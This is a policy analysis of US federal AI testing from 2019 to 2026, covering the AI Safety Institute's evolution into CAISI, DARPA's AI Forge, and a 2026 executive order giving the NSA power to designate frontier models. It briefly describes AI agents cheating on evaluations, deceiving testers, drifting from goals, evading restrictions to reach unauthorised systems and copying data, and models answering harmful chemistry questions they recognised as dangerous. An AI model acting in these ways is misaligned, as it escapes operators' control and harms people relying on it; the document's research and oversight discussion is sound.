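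The act for fiscal 2019 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan panel of fifteen, according to Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021). It was to advise the President and Congress on developing AI for national security and defense. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and Robert Work, deputy defense secretary until 2017, was vice chair. The Defense Secretary chose two members, the Commerce Secretary chose one, and congressional committee leaders chose the rest.

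The commission's whole purpose was defense, so it was not a civilian body with a military seat. It is relevant here because it also made recommendations for civilian agencies. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that more than 19 of the commission's recommendations went into the defense act for fiscal 2021.

The commission's clearest civilian legacy is in research. It urged the government to double non-defense spending on AI research, and NSCAI's *The Final Report* (March 2021) called for national infrastructure to widen access to AI research resources. The National AI Initiative Act, passed as part of the fiscal 2021 defense act, had already required the National Science Foundation to set up a task force on a National AI Research Resource, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). By 2026 the resource had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000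 students, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Researchers at Stanford University had campaigned for something similar, so the commission deserves only part of the credit.

The commission also influenced the debate on computer chips, arguing that the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chipmaking and rebuild its own factories. Congress approved large subsidies for chip factories in 2022. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI*, the commission asked the State and Commerce Departments to align export controls with the Netherlands and Japan, and both countries restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. It also recommended controls on how buyers use high-end chips, citing a supercomputer that supported mass surveillance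 in Xinjiang. Many others in Washington wanted similar policies, so the commission's influence on them is hard to measure.

### The safety institute's first agenda

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to carry out duties President Biden had given the department in an executive order the month before. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) describes the institute's first published agenda, from May 2024. The institute planned to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support organizations in the field. NIST said the plan rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

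In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the work as research on evaluating and reducing safety risks, with the institute giving the companies feedback in cooperation with its British counterpart. No defense agency took part in the announcement.

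On October 24, 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with AI developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests before models were released (White House, 2024). The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", as well as privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression and other civil rights as appropriate.

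The memorandum told the NSA to develop classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks. It made the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, responsible for testing for nuclear and radiological risks and for setting up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests. It also asked for safeguards to keep such tests from being mistaken for weapons development, since checking whether a model can help build a weapon involves some of the same work as trying to build one.

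Agencies that tested AI systems had to send the institute their results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information, and the institute was to tell developers when the government found a model dangerous. It also had to report every year to the President through the national security adviser. The NSA had 120 days to build its tests, and the institute had 180 days to test at least two models, but both deadlines fell after Biden left office.

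### TRAINS

On November 20, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election, the institute announced a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
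- the Department of Homeland Security, including the cybersecurity agency CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The institute chaired the taskforce. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which work on nuclear weapons. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

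Members were to develop test methods together, assess national security risks, and carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The subjects were radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". Testing conventional military capabilities is unusual work for a standards institute, and the October memorandum had not put it on the institute's list. Its inclusion may reflect military influence, since the same announcement named two defense offices, though a civilian could also worry about a model that helps someone build an armed drone.

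The announcement gave members no vote, veto or right of appeal, so the defense seats were closest to consultation on the ladder in the first section. In practice they probably had more influence than that, because Defense and Energy know about real weapons and hacking tools and can run tests that NIST can't run alone.

The institute also needed political support. Trump had promised to repeal the executive order behind it, and Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that the institute's future was uncertain. Its leaders may have seen security agencies that relied on its work as useful allies under a new president, but this is a guess.

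### From safety to standards

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had long been presented as national security measures. He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure by national security standards.

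Under the new task list, CAISI would keep the voluntary agreements with companies and the unclassified tests, but concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American and adversary systems, look for "backdoors" in the adversary systems, help industry write voluntary standards, and resist foreign rules that burdened American technology. It was to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, among other organizations.

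That July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI seventeen tasks. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting page from December 2025, lists some of the resulting projects. They include tests of "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and measurements of foreign political bias in AI models. CAISI also wanted to study how much AI raises workers' productivity, so its program extended beyond weapons and hacking.

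In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in force, and the parties had renegotiated them to fit the new instructions, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators could see what a model could do if someone got around its protections.

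The agreements also support tests in classified settings, where people from across the government may take part and give feedback through TRAINS. The 2024 memorandum had kept unclassified tests at the institute and classified ones mostly at other agencies. Classified testing lets evaluators compare a model's answers with secret knowledge of weapons, but it limits what they can disclose. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published reports on their tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. The May 2026 announcement gave a total number of tests but did not name the models or report findings. Companies also have their own reasons to keep unreleased products secret. CAISI's reports were halted in June 2026.

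Industry groups welcomed the agreements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, called CAISI the right home for evaluating models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. But CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had only just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who had reportedly lost the job after four days.

CAISI's name changed again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported in September that Trump had ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation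 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as in June 2025, apart from the new initials.

### AI Forge

In June 2026 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, published the guide to AI Forge, a university program. DARPA leads the program, working with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, as the AI Action Plan required. The program offers university teams access to computing power and models on the scale that leading companies use, which few universities can afford.

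DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out fifteen research problems, five each in interpretability (explaining why an AI system behaves as it does), control (keeping a system within its operators' intentions and allowing them to correct it), and adversarial robustness (making a system withstand deliberate attack). The problems came partly from a January 2026 workshop that brought together eight AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no university researchers, although they will do the work.

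Much of the program would suit a civilian safety institute. One research problem is to design closed environments for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Researchers are to assume that an agent's goals may differ from its operator's. Another problem is to develop tests that can catch deception and "goal drift", and that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

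The guide's military purpose shows in some of its choices. It calls for controls that don't degrade "mission effectiveness". It acknowledges that an enemy could gradually corrupt a system that uses continual learning, meaning one that keeps changing as it takes in new data, but states that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. Researchers may work on making such systems safer, but the guide leaves out the question of whether to build them, which a hospital regulator might consider first.

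### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The table compares the May 2024 plan, the October memorandum and the founding of TRAINS with CAISI's task list and projects, the May 2026 agreements and AI Forge.

| Subject | 2024 | Mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Institute tests unclassified, NSA classified | On CAISI's task list | Kept |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Institute tests; plans for classified tests elsewhere | On CAISI's task list | Kept |
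| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department leads | Part of TRAINS, absent from CAISI's list | Kept outside the institute |
| Conventional military capabilities | Added with TRAINS in November | Part of TRAINS | Kept |
| Privacy, discrimination, free expression | Tests "as appropriate" | Absent | Dropped |
| Harassment and impersonation | Institute to write guidance | Absent | Dropped |
| Loss of control | Tests of "system autonomy" | Absent from CAISI's list; research in AI Forge | Moved |
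| Alignment | Within safety research | Absent from CAISI's list; research in AI Forge | Moved |
| Backdoors and influence in foreign AI | Not a named task | On CAISI's task list | Added |
| International AI competition | Not a named task | On CAISI's task list | Added |
| Foreign regulation of American AI | Not a named task | CAISI to resist it | Added |
| Company agreements | Two | Five | Expanded |

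Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop or correct it. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue the goals people intended. In 2024 the institute had to test whether models could carry out malicious acts on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. CAISI's later task list includes neither, though it introduces its examples of demonstrable risks with "such as", so it could cover others. Some of this work continued. By November 2026 the center's research blog included a post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, the kind of behavior alignment researchers study.

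AI Forge only partly makes up for the omission. It funds methods that may work in future, whereas the 2024 memorandum called for testing particular commercial models before public release. As of mid-2026, the published lists did not clearly assign that testing to any civilian agency.

### Did the military seats narrow the agenda?

The risks that remained are consistent with the idea that security agencies influenced the priorities. Agencies on the taskforce had an interest in nearly all of them, such as the NSA in hacking and the Energy Department in chemical and biological weapons. No agency there had a similar interest in discrimination and harassment, which were dropped.

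But the Defense Department and the NSA already had their roles in the autumn of 2024, and the memorandum that gave the NSA its tests also kept civil rights on the institute's list. The broad agenda ended after the change of president. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a remark that Khlaaf and Myers West quote, and Britain renamed its institute the same month. Lutnick then rewrote the American list in a single step, complaining about regulation and censorship. Several of his additions, including resistance to foreign rules and American dominance of technical standards, more obviously serve companies than the military.

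The secretary could rename the institute by press release because no statute established it. In January 2026 members of Congress were still planning a bill to put CAISI into statute, according to Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*. Without a statute, the institute has little protection from the secretary's opinions, regardless of who else takes part in its work.

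Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw the renaming as a choice to put speed and global competition ahead of long-term risk and public accountability. That is too strong, because the center continued testing, and by May 2026 Axios was describing a White House shift back toward safety. He was right, though, that the change came from political leaders with a different view of the purpose of AI policy.

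So military participation probably did not remove subjects from the agenda, but it may have helped some of them survive by giving the center a purpose that a skeptical administration respected. The agencies' influence is hard to separate from Lutnick's here, because he and the agencies both favored national security subjects.

Military influence is easier to see in the conditions of testing. Between 2024 and 2026, the civilian center accepted classified settings for testing under its own agreements, and the government began a defense-led research program. But models also became much more capable, which might have led even a civilian institute without military members to want secret threat information for its tests. Minutes from TRAINS that recorded what NIST's staff had planned before the other agencies spoke would help distinguish the two explanations.

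### Whose idea of safety

Khlaaf and Myers West worry about influence in the opposite direction. They argue that, through "safety co-option", AI companies and AI safety groups have weakened military safety standards. Engineers traditionally call a system safe for a particular use and setting when evidence shows that its risk is below a limit society has accepted. A "safety case" is the structured argument that the system meets this standard. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies have borrowed the term for general statements about what a model can or can't do, without a defined use or an agreed risk limit. A military buyer may then mistake a model that has passed a company's tests for one that is safe to rely on in war.

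The difference is large in practice. One engineering scale that they reproduce has four levels, and the third requires a system to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. To be 95 percent confident that a system meets that limit, a tester would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, because a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The fourth level needs about 30,000 trials. In a test of dangerous capabilities, one usable answer about a weapon from a model with its safeguards removed is enough for the evaluator to learn what mattered.

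Khlaaf and Myers West write that Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to assess generative AI, relied on general capability tests and was then replaced by an office for rapid experimentation. They contrast those tests with aviation certification, in which regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and would never certify "vehicles" in general.

The best reply to this criticism is that the government's civilian testers were never supposed to certify weapons. The 2024 memorandum left evaluations of AI for the government's own national security use to the agencies that wanted the systems, not to the institute. Officials can learn from a capability test what an attacker might do with a commercial model, which is useful even though the test doesn't show whether the model is reliable in battle. The paper also dismisses some concerns about autonomous AI as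 speculative, a position that is harder to defend when NIST's researchers write about agents that cheat on tests.

AI Forge complicates the reply, because CAISI now also helps choose research for military systems. But the program calls for evidence much closer to what Khlaaf and Myers West want, including repeatable measurements and tests under realistic conditions that could support a formal assurance case. If it delivers that evidence, the military will have gained stricter standards from the partnership.

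### A boundary around civilian research

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 paper on AI in weapons, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues recommend a boundary between civilian and military AI research as one of five measures. They argue that defense money, equipment and staff increasingly mix with university work, and that this can affect what scientists may publish, whom a department may hire and which foreign colleagues it may work with. Students may end up on military projects they did not choose.

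They ask universities and companies to publish their own rules, disclose military funding, and keep civilian and military staff, models and budgets apart. Students would do classified work only if they opted in. Review boards could examine sensitive projects, as they already do for dangerous biology research. The proposal is moderate, since they concede that some collaboration is inevitable and that no single policy fits every institution. One author teaches at the Army War College.

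AI Forge is a concrete example of their concern. DARPA writes that a dedicated focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that national security needs. A young researcher who wants to study interpretability on the most capable models may find that the available grant comes with research questions set by the military. However, the guide is public and does not require the research to be secret.

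DARPA responds that private companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. A strict separation would leave universities with less money for work on AI control, which civilians need as much as the armed forces do. It would also keep independent scientists away from military systems that governments will build anyway. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves want AI researchers involved at every stage of regulating those systems. The boundary they propose therefore makes most sense as a rule about disclosure and consent.

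It would also work better if researchers had an alternative. The obvious civilian one is the National AI Research Resource, which exists partly because of a commission on national security. As of January 2026, Congress had still not made the resource permanent.

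## The NSA decides which AI models are covered, June to September 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic found that its newest AI model, Mythos, could uncover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders could fix them. The company gave about 150 cyber defense organizations a preview of the model instead of releasing it publicly, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The White House began looking for a way to test such models before release.

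On May 4, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a civilian White House office, was discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of the AI models that federal, state and local governments use. That month, Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access to models that could help hackers, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department. Civilians in both parties therefore supported a defense role in testing before Trump signed anything.

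### Section 3, clause by clause

Trump signed the order on June 2. Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to set up a test and a voluntary program around it. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the President's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST). The order does not mention CAISI, although the center was already testing models.

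Clause (a) requires the three departments to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", a set of tasks for scoring different models on the same scale. The tasks might include finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. The departments must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Breaking Defense wrote that the order assigned the benchmark to the NSA, but the text assigns it to all three departments, two of which are civilian.

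The next sentence gives the NSA the power to decide which models are covered: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The Treasury and Commerce are not on that list.

"Such a determination" could mean the verdict on each model, as most readers take it, or the setting of the threshold, which is the only determination the preceding sentence mentions. Clause (b) adds to the uncertainty because it lets developers ask "the Federal Government", not the NSA, whether a model qualifies. On either reading, the NSA director makes the final decision on an essential step, but the order doesn't clearly give the director sole authority to judge every model.

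Under clause (b), the departments must design a voluntary framework with AI developers, who may then do three things:

1. ask whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

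The text counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government's access would begin on September 1 at the earliest, two months before the public release.

Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The clause does not affect the government's other legal powers.

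### The draft that Trump rejected

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but postponed the signing hours before the ceremony, CyberScoop reported that day. In that draft, the government's access could last 90 days instead of 30, so in the example above, access could have begun on July 3.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the reversal to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks welcomed the final version, telling followers that 30 days would let companies comply without delaying their releases.

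The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the two texts and found only one other notable change. The draft had the departments consult NIST's director, while the signed order has them consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through that director. This puts a Cabinet member between NIST and the other agencies. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, since the order was otherwise almost unchanged.

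Industry pressure cut the maximum period of access by two-thirds but seems to have left the NSA's power to designate models intact. The companies were mainly concerned about the wait before they could release a product, which matters more to a business than which agency does the testing.

### Who holds which seat

The table places each participant on the ladder of seats from the first section. Only the first two rows are military seats.

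| Participant | Building the test and the framework | Deciding what is covered |
|---|---|---|
| NSA director, for the Secretary of War | Joint responsibility | Designation authority |
| Other Pentagon officials | Through the NSA | Consultation, as appropriate |
| Treasury | Joint responsibility | None |
| CISA, for Homeland Security | Joint responsibility | Consultation |
| National Cyber Director | Consultation | Consultation |
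| President's science adviser | Consultation | Consultation |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consultation | None |
| AI developers | Help design the framework | May ask for a decision |

Joint responsibility is close to concurrence on the ladder, though not an exact match. The order has no voting rule for the three departments, so any of them could probably delay the others until the White House stepped in. The Treasury and CISA have this power as much as the NSA does.

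None of the participants has a formal right of appeal. A Cabinet member who disagrees with the NSA can still go to the President, but the order sets no procedure or deadline for this, unlike the rules for export licenses.

Differences in staffing make the NSA's position stronger than the table suggests. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials and left it without a Senate-confirmed leader. The Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to direct work on AI. The NSA also lost leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a political purge, but largely escaped deep cuts. An agency that shares responsibility but has few specialists will often defer to a partner that has more, as NIST did to the NSA on the Dual_EC_DRBG random number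 generator.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2 of the order gives the NSA a weaker role in a second project, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The order gave the Treasury 30 days, until July 2, to form the clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that choose to join. The Treasury must consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director but does not need their agreement.

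The clearinghouse has to handle the many flaws that models like Mythos can find. It first coordinates software scanning so that groups don't search the same programs or disrupt each other's tests. It then checks that reported flaws are real, ranks the repairs and helps distribute the patches. The order separately directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

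The clearinghouse exists only to repair flaws, whereas the Vulnerabilities Equities Process lets the government keep a flaw secret and use it for spying. But the order sets no rule on what the NSA may do, before a patch is ready, with a flaw it learns about through the clearinghouse. A civilian department controls the clearinghouse, which offers some protection if the department's staff know which flaws the NSA has seen.

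### The reports that stopped

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, a civilian who works for the President, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

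The instruction came as concern grew that advanced models, including Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so the halt may also have settled a contest between offices.

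On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to secure critical systems. He argued that companies and outside researchers build on published evaluations, and that CAISI had warned American businesses in its reports about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI had also compared a DeepSeek model with American ones as recently as May 1.

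The order gives the three departments a joint duty to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and does not name anyone to decide what is appropriate. Budd also wrote that it let the NSA director decide when to share them, but the text has no such provision.

Some published tests could help attackers, such as a report that explains how testers got a model to attack a network. But a report showing that a publicly downloadable Chinese model is easy to hijack mostly helps people who were thinking of using it. Officials could have asked CAISI to remove sensitive methods and continue with the rest, which is roughly what Budd requested.

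The center has resumed only some of its publishing. On October 20, by then renamed, it issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on accidents in AI training and testing. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the center was seeking public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its users. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI.) Both documents concern methods. An Associated Press story of November 8, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing was too broad, given the October guidance, but the center had not resumed publishing reports on particular models.

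The same AP story, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits the pattern of the June instruction, in which civilians close to the President restricted a civilian agency, with no defense official identified as taking part.

### The unpublished framework

The framework was separate from the classified benchmark, and the order did not classify it. On August 3 a White House official said the administration had finished it by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official added that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it and that only participating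 companies would get the details.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the text and asked that developers remain free to run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users, without government interference. The White House agreed, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the other companies at a staff-level meeting on August 4.

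People briefed at that meeting described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source (the developer keeps the model's inner workings private), with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

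This definition differs from the order's in two ways. The order has one test, a score on a hacking benchmark, and does not exempt open models, which anyone can download and modify. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. An open model with the same hacking skill as a covered one would therefore escape review, although its maker could not recall it once people had downloaded it. The exclusion also makes the NSA's power to designate models narrower than the order's text suggests. Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent supporter of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, but Axios did not report that he had asked for the exclusion.

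The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for the records, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The government handed over 132 pages within days, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Around the start of November, the National Cyber Director's office refused to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

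Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Secrecy about the benchmark has a plausible defense. Campus Technology notes that detailed tests of offensive hacking could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems, and a company that knew the questions could also train its model to score below the threshold. Neither reason applies to the rules on confidentiality, access logs and the choice of trusted partners, which the White House could have published while keeping the test secret.

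The White House issued the June instruction and also decided to withhold the framework. The NSA's participation can explain why the benchmark is classified, although Biden had already ordered the agency to develop classified hacking tests in 2024. The framework is unclassified and three departments wrote it, so the NSA's participation doesn't explain why the public can't read it.

### What a hacking test leaves out

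A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would fall below the order's threshold, as would one that often ignored its operators' instructions but had no special hacking skill. The benchmark also leaves out discrimination, fraud and other everyday harms. Concern about biological weapons was part of the background to the halt on CAISI's reports, yet the order officials were carrying out created no test for biological risk. The framework's reference to "national security risks" may be broader, but outsiders can't tell without a definition.

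The civilian center continued some of the other testing. On October 28 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, published DualChem, the first benchmark from the partnership it began with the center in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The questions measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Scale kept them private so that developers could not train models on them.

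Scale tried about 30 leading models on DualChem. On average, they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Models often identified a question's dangerous use and answered anyway. The researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The government, not Scale, chose chemistry as the subject.

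Biological testing is harder to trace. It probably continued, because it stayed on CAISI's list of tasks and the June instruction still allowed internal testing. Without published reports, nobody outside the government can tell how many models the center has tested or what it found.

Work on loss of control also continued, with the NSA's help. The NSA (2026) described the October guidance as advice on "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant real-world actions that their users did not intend. Its examples include agents that get around restrictions to reach unauthorized systems, copy sensitive data elsewhere, or find and exploit flaws to gain access. The guidance lists ten practices for preparing for, containing and reporting such incidents. On November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a related meeting in May, which had more than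 400 participants and also covered unintended actions by AI systems.

The NSA's participation is evidence against the idea that a defense agency will ignore risks other than enemy attack. However, the incidents it chose are close to its existing work, since an agent that breaks into a system does much the same damage as a hacker. The guidance advises organizations that run their own tests and, unlike the 2024 memorandum, does not require the government to check a particular model for such behavior before its release.

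### The tester as a user

The framework covers only the most capable closed models, but the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on August 27 that the agency wanted access to "all" models. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on government computers, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model.

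The agency had its own reasons to want the models. The *New York Times* had reported that month that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A June national security directive required defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.

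The NSA therefore helps decide which models the government should examine before release, and it may also want to use those models to break into foreign networks. Both jobs require early access, so the agency has an incentive to set a low threshold that covers more models. The order calls for limits on how the government uses models that developers submit, but leaves the details to the unpublished framework. A company that submits a model for safety testing can read those terms, but its customers can't, including foreign ones whose networks the NSA might target.

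Secrecy also makes claims hard to check. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A U.S. official later told an *Economist* editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA had been using Mythos to test the security of its own internal networks, according to Defense One (2026). The two accounts are similar, since a security test is an attempt to break in. But no public report shows how many systems the model entered or how well they were protected.

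### Commerce restricts Fable 5

The Commerce Department took the first binding action against an American AI model, although the order had only asked other departments to consult it. On June 12, its Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version Anthropic had released to the public days earlier. The bureau relied on its power over exports, which can include giving a foreigner access to controlled technology even inside the United States.

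According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted on another company's tip that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. That company was probably Amazon. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic with Bessent. Online services usually can't tell which users are foreign nationals, and Forlini writes that the restriction effectively took both models off the market. Anthropic then strengthened the models' security with the government's help, and the administration lifted the restriction.

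No classified benchmark existed yet, so the NSA director could not have designated either model under the order. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. The dispute shows that a formal designation may matter little if another agency can act on a competitor's tip. It also weakens the assumption that the order's voluntary process replaced compulsory controls, because a developer that takes part can still face an export restriction.

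It is unclear whether the Pentagon influenced the bureau. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department over military uses of its models, and the restriction raised the question of whether that dispute had played a part. Allies of the administration denied that it had. The people known to have been involved in the complaint were civilians at Amazon, the Treasury and Commerce.

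### Disputing the label

Koopman, who objects to the secret benchmark, said, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, agrees that developers would struggle to challenge a designation, since the record is classified and the order has no public standard. It also notes that the order sets no deadline for telling a company whether its model is covered when the company asks. Section 5 of the order includes the usual statement that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court against the government.

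On August 3, five Democratic senators, including Warner, asked the administration who would classify models, whether independent experts would take part, and what appeal developers would have. An appeal matters only if classification has consequences. The order attaches no penalty to being covered, but WSGR Data Advisor calls a covered model "a strong candidate" for export controls, and Campus Technology lists other sources of pressure on companies, such as government contracts and research funding. A company that refused to take part could face any of these pressures even if the government never called participation mandatory.

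The defenders' best textual argument is nevertheless that the program is voluntary. Clause (c) rules out licensing, and a developer that ignores the NSA's label breaks no rule in the order. For this reason, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order does almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected instead to "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and called the order a win for the military-industrial complex.

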